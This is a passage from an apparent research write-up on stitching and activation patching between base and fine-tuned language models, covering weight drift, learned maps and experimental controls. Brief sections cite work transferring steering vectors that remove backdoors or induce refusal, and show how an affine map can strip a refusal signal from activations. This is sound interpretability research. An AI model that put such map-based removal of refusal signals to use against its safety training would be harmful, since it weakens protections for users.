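The image experiment supports this explanation. The network had to recognise whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and it could answer with any even digit for an even image or any odd digit for an odd one. Supervised training with arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but supervised training with the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions caused less. If activations behave similarly, supervised fine-tuning on answers that already have high probability under the base model should preserve compatibility better than fine-tuning on another model's answers.

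Many comparisons of released models also confound the training method with the amount of training. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning at the same peak learning rate, but for only 100 training steps. The batch settings suggest about 800 weight updates, giving a ceiling of 0.0008, less than a tenth of that for the supervised stage. The Nemotron pair's low coordinate-matching scores are consistent with a gradual loss of similarity during its unusually long reinforcement learning, but differences in models and data could also explain them.

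Sparse weight changes are not strong evidence of compatibility either. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) among studies suggesting that reinforcement learning changes relatively few weights, and an earlier comparison in PRISM put the share at about 5%. Rounding may explain some of this sparsity. Developers often save weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values near 0.016 are about 0.0001 apart. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, such a weight needs about 60 steps in the same direction before its saved value changes, so many small changes may not appear in a checkpoint. Even when few weights change, those changes can disrupt a feature that a patch depends on.

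### Is the decline gradual or sudden?

Similarity scores appear to fall gradually. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) changed 16 language models by adding noise, reducing the precision of their weights, or inserting LoRA adapters of different sizes. Every similarity measure showed more drift as the changes grew. The largest adapters, with rank 64 or a starting scale of 0.1, reduced accuracy by 5 to 18%. These changes were artificial, not successive stages of fine-tuning. Raju's drift score, like CKA, can't detect a rotation.

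Even if drift is gradual, its effect on a patch may not be proportional. In the earlier plural example, a 30-degree turn kept 87% of the signal but added interference along another direction at 50% of the original strength. A 10-degree turn keeps 98% and adds 17%, while a 60-degree turn keeps 50% and adds 87%. Interference can therefore become a problem well before the original signal is lost.

Accuracy can make a steady decline look sudden. Suppose the right answer leads its only competitor by 3 logits, and drift reduces this lead to 2, 1 and finally just below 0. The loss rises from 0.05 to 0.13, 0.31 and 0.69, but the top answer changes only at the last step. If many examples have similar leads, accuracy stays high until those leads approach 0, then drops quickly.

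The released models don't show a clear threshold at which compatibility breaks. Sparse autoencoders failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, which suggests that a large enough change can break tools built on the base model. Successive Tulu stages became more dependent on their own early layers. Neither result shows how compatibility changed between checkpoints, or how much of the change came from the amount of training.

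### An experiment on steps and learning rate

The experiments above mostly measure forgetting, average activations or behaviour. To measure compatibility directly, researchers could fine-tune one base model with several combinations of learning rate and number of steps, then stitch each result to the base. Choosing combinations with the same ceiling would separate the effect of the learning rate from that of total movement:

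| Learning rate | Steps for a ceiling of 0.001 | Steps for a ceiling of 0.01 | Steps for a ceiling of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The runs should use a constant learning rate after a brief warm-up, so that their checkpoints are comparable. They should use the same batch size and the same set of examples, with shorter runs repeating fewer of them. The ten-step run would need a separate check, because warm-up would take up much of it.

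At each checkpoint, researchers could join the two models at several depths, in both directions, and calculate

stitching loss = loss of the hybrid − the higher loss of the two complete models

A positive value would mean that the hybrid predicts text worse than either original. Researchers should measure this value on ordinary text and on the fine-tuning task, and record the actual weight change, the centred cosine and the accuracy of reused probes at the same checkpoints. Repeating each run with different batches would show how much the results vary by chance.

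Missing information could also raise the stitching loss, particularly on the new task. A second set of runs could reduce this problem by continuing to train the base model on more of its original kind of text. The two complete models would then have nearly the same abilities, so a high stitching loss would be much stronger evidence that their layers had become incompatible. If the loss rose steadily with the actual weight change, compatibility would be declining gradually. If it stayed near zero and then climbed steeply at the same amount of weight change in several runs, that would be good evidence of a threshold.

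## When is a learned map between the two streams needed?

A base model and its fine-tuned version have residual streams of the same width, so researchers can copy activations between them directly. A learned map is worth adding only if the unchanged activations disrupt the receiving model and a simple map repairs the damage on ordinary text. Released models have shown little sign of needing one. Zhou's fitted rotation had almost no effect, and Tao and colleagues' linear map between caches didn't consistently help. A flexible map also risks performing part of the task itself or removing the change the researchers want to study.

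### Types of map

Let x be the sender's activation for a token and y the receiver's activation for the same token at the same layer, both as row vectors. Their averages over many tokens are x̄ and ȳ. A map T translates x before the patch, so the receiver gets T(x). The table lists the main choices of T for a stream of 4,096 coordinates. Each map can also correct everything the maps above it can.

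| Map | T(x) | Values to fit | What it can newly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean shift | x + (ȳ − x̄) | 4,096 | A constant offset |
| Shift and rotation | (x − x̄)R + ȳ | About 8.4 million | A global rotation of the basis |
| Affine map | (x − x̄)M + ȳ | About 16.8 million | Stretched directions, and features that have moved relative to one another |
| Neural network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units | Nonlinear | About 33.6 million | Some nonlinear differences |

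A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has one angle for each pair of coordinates, or about 8.4 million angles. An affine map has a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix plus a shift, or about 16.8 million parameters.

The shift requires only two averages, and the Procrustes formula given earlier provides R. For the affine map, the usual choice is ridge regression. If X and Y hold the centred activations, with one row per token, ridge regression minimises

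‖XM − Y‖² + λ‖M‖²

and the solution is

M = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

The penalty λ stops M from fitting noise in directions along which the activations hardly vary. But it also shrinks M towards zero, which is a poor default for two models that started with identical weights. Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing, so Y = X. M should then be the identity, but if the squared activations along some direction add up to s, ridge regression multiplies that part of the signal by s/(s + λ). When s = λ, half of it disappears. It makes more sense to penalise the distance from the identity:

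‖XM − Y‖² + λ‖M − I‖²

M = I + (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ(Y − X)

This map leaves activations alone unless the data support a change.

An affine map needs a lot of data because each output coordinate depends on 4,097 fitted values. Without a regularization penalty, it can match 4,097 training tokens exactly even if the two models have nothing in common. With twice as many independent tokens, the squared error is about half its true value on the training tokens and about double on new ones. With 100,000, both errors are within about 5% of the true value. Tokens from the same text are related, so a real fit needs more of them, and the map should be tested on texts not used for fitting.

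Some methods also adjust the length of the mapped vector. *SuperAI* (2026), which transfers capabilities between different models, uses a rotation only to set the direction of the new activation. If r is the rotated vector in the receiver's coordinates, the receiver gets

ȳ + ‖y − ȳ‖ r/‖r‖

so the result is as far from the receiver's average as its own activation would be. This prevents unusually long vectors, but it also discards information. If fine-tuning made a whole activation stronger without changing its direction, a patch with this correction wouldn't carry the change.

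### Matching activations or lowering the loss

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to fit a map. Direct matching brings T(x) as close as possible to y. Task loss matching ignores y and trains T to improve the output of the stitched model, while the weights of both original models stay frozen. If L stands for the receiver's later layers, the two methods minimise the averages of

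direct matching: ‖T(x) − y‖²

task loss matching: loss(L(T(x)), target)

The target can be the correct answer or the receiver's own prediction. The formulas for the shift, the rotation and the ridge map all use direct matching.

Direct matching treats all errors of the same size alike, even though later layers may amplify some and suppress others. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched together two large vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. Direct matching made the activations at the junction almost identical, but the final features differed much more, especially when the junction was in an early layer. Training the map to match the receiver's final features reduced this mismatch.

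Task loss matching also performed poorly at early junctions. With DINOv2's first two layers feeding SigLIP2, it reached only 25.1% accuracy at classifying satellite images, compared with 49.4% for direct matching and 51.4% for matching the final features. A good map existed, but training on the task loss didn't find it. A trained map may therefore fail because of the optimisation, even when the models are compatible.

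### Maps between models of different sizes

A map is necessary when the two models' streams have different widths. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between smaller and larger models from the same family. They trained each map to match the other model's activations directly, because training on the next-token loss would have required gradients through the later layers of both models. They fitted the maps in both directions together, with a penalty if one map didn't undo the other.

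The table shows the next-token loss on web text. For the last column, the smaller model's activations were mapped into the larger model's coordinates and back, and the smaller model then ran its remaining layers on the result.

| Models | Smaller model | Larger model | Small early layers, large later layers | Large early layers, small later layers | Small model after a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
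| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

The round trip barely raised the Gemma 2B model's loss, so the map had preserved nearly all the information that model's later layers needed. But when the 9B model's later layers received the mapped activations, the loss was 0.76 higher than the 2B model's alone. A map can therefore preserve the information in an activation without putting it in a form the receiving model can use.

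A base model and its fine-tuned version seem to fit together better than most of these pairs, even without a map. The losses of Laubrock's OLMo 2 hybrids, calculated from their perplexities, differ by at most 0.14. This comparison is only rough because it involves different texts and models.

Chen and colleagues also used their maps to transfer steering vectors that change the language of a response. A German vector from Gemma 9B made the 2B model answer in German 79% of the time, almost as often as the 2B model's own vector (81%). A Bulgarian vector worked 1% of the time, compared with 31% for the 2B model's own. In the other direction, a French vector from the 2B model worked 69% of the time in the 9B model, compared with 9% for the 9B model's own. The quality of the original vector evidently matters as well as the quality of the map, so transfer success doesn't measure compatibility alone.

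Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also transferred steering vectors from Gemma 2B to 9B through an affine map. They propose that models trained on similar data draw on a common set of features, and that each model projects these features linearly into its own stream. In simplified form,

x = fP_A + b_A

y = fP_B + b_B

where f combines the active features, P_A and P_B are the projections, and b_A and b_B are constants. If fine-tuning leaves the projection unchanged, then P_A = P_B and y = x + (b_B − b_A). The only map the two models need is a mean shift.

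This argument assumes that the same text activates the same features equally strongly in both models. Fine-tuning often breaks that assumption, as Galichin and colleagues found for chat models. A map fitted to the activations adjusts for changes in a feature's activity as well as changes in its direction, because the fit can't distinguish between them.

### Maps between a base model and its fine-tune

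The tuned lens provides some evidence that a base model and its fine-tuned version don't need a learned map between their streams. At each layer, the lens uses an affine map to translate the residual stream into the form it takes at the last layer, then decodes a next-token prediction with the output matrix. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that maps fitted on a base model also work well on its fine-tuned versions. For example, LLaMA 13B's maps worked well without further training on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, when paired with Vicuna's output matrix. The two models' streams must therefore be similar enough for one set of maps to work on both, although the lens decodes only information relevant to the next token.

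Laubrock's results for OLMo 2 support the same conclusion. On his authorship task, a hybrid of the fine-tuned model's first six layers and the base model's remaining layers scored −0.48, almost the same as the complete fine-tuned model (−0.50) and well below the base model (−0.12). The fine-tuned layers' activations, passed on unchanged, were enough to carry over the drop in performance. However, all these scores are fairly close to chance, so the evidence is weak.

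In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used learned maps to transfer steering vectors that remove backdoors or make a model refuse harmful prompts. They also fitted autoencoders, neural networks that encode an input in an intermediate form and then decode it, to map between base and fine-tuned models. They describe these maps as reliable "lightweight safety switches" that can turn a behaviour on or off.

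A switch may be useful whether or not the two models share a basis. To show that the models need a map, an experiment would have to find that the autoencoder works better than copying the activations unchanged, and the abstract reports no such comparison. Even if the autoencoder clearly did better, the reason could be either that it translates between different coordinates or that it has learned to add the fine-tuned behaviour to the base model's activations.

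Another kind of map needs no training because it uses the models' token embeddings. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, use the scores that a GPT-style model's output matrix gives to each token. If two models share a vocabulary, these scores can serve as a common language. Let E_A and E_B be their output matrices, with one column per token. The map is

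T(x) = xE_A E_B⁺

where E_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which converts the scores back into B's coordinates. This ignores normalisation. Dar and colleagues used the approach to transfer a film-review classifier to a model that had only had general pretraining. In 30% of cases the result reached 70% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%.

For a base model and its fine-tune, this map is more useful for detecting a global rotation than for translating between the two streams. If fine-tuning leaves the output matrix unchanged, then E_A E_A⁺ = I and the map is the identity. If fine-tuning had rotated the whole model, so that y = xR and E_B = RᵀE_A, the map would recover R exactly. Researchers can do this check without running either model, but it would miss a feature that changed direction only in the middle layers.

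### When the map does the receiver's work

A map trained on the task loss can succeed by bypassing the layers it is supposed to test. Suppose a fine-tuned model computes the answer to a sum by layer 20, while the base model normally computes it in later layers. The map could send the fine-tuned model's "answer" direction to a direction that raises that answer's score in the base model. The hybrid would then be accurate even though the base model's later layers had not computed the answer.

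Grant (2025) points out in *Model Alignment Search* that a map only has to produce a few states that lead to the right outputs, and these needn't vary the way the receiver's natural activations do. In a task with two possible answers, two fixed vectors could be enough. A successful map therefore doesn't show that the two models perform the task in the same way.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this with image classifiers. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, then joined layers within the same network. The best match for any layer should be that layer itself. Direct matching always identified the correct layer, but task loss matching did so for only 64% of the ResNet layers and 24% of the transformer layers.

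When a layer was joined to itself, the map started as the identity, which already gave the network's normal output. Training still sometimes moved the map towards producing activations that a detector could distinguish from the network's usual ones. A map trained between a base model and its fine-tune may therefore not stay close to the identity, even if it starts there.

Direct matching can also mislead. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a classifier on images in which the colour of an added pixel gave away the class. They then fed its activations through a learned map into the later layers of an ordinary classifier. When they joined the networks at a deep layer, the hybrid agreed closely with the ordinary classifier whichever fitting method they used, even though the two classifiers relied on different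 information. In another experiment, the maps used coloured pixels that neither classifier had seen in training.

They solve this by changing the images used to fit the map. They start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's activation is nearly the same as for a real image. The receiver may still respond to the two inputs very differently. They fit the map to the receiver's responses to the adjusted noise, then test it on real images. If the two models are insensitive to different changes in the input, the map learns the wrong correspondence and the hybrid performs badly. With the classifier that relied on coloured pixels, agreement fell to chance.

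All these experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in language models. They are still a good reason to include controls when a map has millions of fitted values. Mai and colleagues insert the same trainable map into a single model, which shows how much the extra training can achieve without a second model. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights. If a map from that network works nearly as well as one from the trained network, most of the success comes from the map and the receiver.

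Grant restricts the map instead. His method learns a rotation Q for each model that gathers the information relevant to a behaviour into a few coordinates, then exchanges only those. For a patch from A into B, with activations written as columns, the new state is

Q_B⁻¹((I − D)Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A)

where D selects the exchanged coordinates. The same rotations have to work from A to B, from B to A and between different inputs to the same model. This leaves a map less room to exploit a shortcut that works in only one direction.

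### When the map removes the effect of fine-tuning

A map fitted between a base model and its fine-tune can remove the effect of fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector v to the activation of every chat prompt, and v makes the model polite. Copying the fine-tuned activations into the base model should make it polite too. But if researchers first apply a mean shift fitted on chat prompts, that shift is exactly −v. It cancels v, the base model behaves as before, and the researchers wrongly conclude that the activations didn't encode politeness.

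This could easily happen in practice. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the average change in activations carried much of the fine-tuned model's new preference for an animal. A mean shift fitted on the same prompts would have removed that change.

An affine map can remove a behaviour that appears on only some prompts. Suppose the base model marks harmful requests along a direction u, and fine-tuning adds a refusal signal in a perpendicular direction v whenever that mark is present:

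x = y + 5(y·u)v

Here y is the base activation, x is the fine-tuned one, and u and v have length 1. Fine-tuning hasn't changed the component along u, so y·u = x·u, and subtracting 5(x·u)v from x recovers y exactly. This subtraction is linear in x, so an affine map can learn it and remove the refusal signal completely.

In the opposite direction, from base to fine-tuned, the map would add the refusal signal to the base model's activations. Patching these into the fine-tuned model could make it seem that the base model already represented refusal. *Task Matrices* (2025) uses this effect deliberately. It fits a linear map from a base model's activations to the fine-tuned model's final activations on the fine-tuning data, then uses the map's output in place of the fine-tuned model's own activations. This map is meant to include the effect of fine-tuning, but a patching study needs a map that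 leaves it out.

Fitting the map on neutral text, where the behaviour under study is absent, reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because neutral text may still contain weak traces of the same features. Neutral text may also vary too little along the directions that matter for the task to determine how to map them. Penalising the map's distance from the identity helps, because the map then leaves those directions almost unchanged.

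### A procedure for choosing a map

These problems suggest starting with no map and adding freedom only when it clearly helps:

1. Copy the receiver's own activations back into it at the chosen layer and tokens. The outputs should match its normal ones. If they don't, the patching code has a fault that no map should be used to hide.
2. Copy the sender's activations unchanged, using the task's own inputs, and measure the loss on those prompts as well as the accuracy of the answers. Do the same on ordinary text. If the hybrid predicts text about as well as the weaker of the two complete models, it doesn't need a map.
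3. Otherwise, fit a mean shift on neutral text, then a shift with a rotation, then an affine map. Test each one on different neutral texts.
4. Refit each map after shuffling the sender's tokens, so that they no longer correspond to the receiver's. The real map should do much better than this control.
5. Adopt the simplest map that restores the receiver's general function, measured on text unrelated to the task. Keep it fixed for the task itself, and report the results with and without it.

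The neutral text should have the same format as the task, so neutral conversations would suit a chat experiment better than web text. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on web text and left out special tokens, so their results don't show whether such a map would work on chat prompts. Tokens with massive activations need separate treatment because they can dominate a squared-error fit, and SAEs trained on base models already reconstruct them badly.

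Shuffling doesn't change the averages, so it has no effect on a mean shift, and a random shift of the same length is a better control. An affine map fitted on plenty of shuffled data gives the receiver roughly its average activation at every token. If the patch covers the whole prompt, the output should be very poor. If it covers only a few tokens, the receiver may recover what it needs from the others, and the control measures how much of the apparent success comes from that. The control can't detect whether the map itself performs computation that the receiver should be doing. Fitting the map to match the receiver's activations directly, instead of training it on the task loss, reduces that risk. A map from a network with random weights is a stricter test.

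### An invented example

In this invented example, a base model solves 40% of a set of maths problems, and its fine-tuned version solves 80%. Their losses on neutral text are 2.30 and 2.35. A researcher copies the fine-tuned model's residual stream into the base model at layer 20, at every token. Copying the base model's own stream back into it leaves its loss at 2.30 and its accuracy at 40%, as it should.

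| Map | Fitted on | Loss on new neutral text | Loss with the control map | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.75 | – | 58% |
| Mean shift | Neutral text | 2.42 | 3.10 | 71% |
| Shift and rotation | Neutral text | 2.41 | 10.20 | 70% |
| Affine map | Neutral text | 2.40 | 7.50 | 72% |
| Affine map | Maths problems | 2.90 | 7.60 | 43% |

Without a map, the hybrid's loss is 0.40 higher than that of the weaker complete model. The mean shift reduces this excess to 0.07, while a random shift of the same length increases it. The rotation and the affine map fit millions more values but lower the loss by only another 0.01 or 0.02, so the mean shift is the better choice. A constant offset caused most of the disruption, and a rotated basis would explain very little of it.

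The patch closes 78% of the gap in maths accuracy with the shift and 45% without it. With the affine map fitted on maths problems, it closes only 8%. That map was fitted to turn the fine-tuned model's activations on these problems back into the base model's, which removed most of the improvement. If the researcher had tried only that map, layer 20 would have appeared to carry almost none of the new skill.

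The shift itself could be improving the base model's maths. The researcher can test this by adding the shift to the base model's own activations. If accuracy stays at about 40%, the shift isn't working as a steering vector, and the gain is more likely to come from the copied activations.
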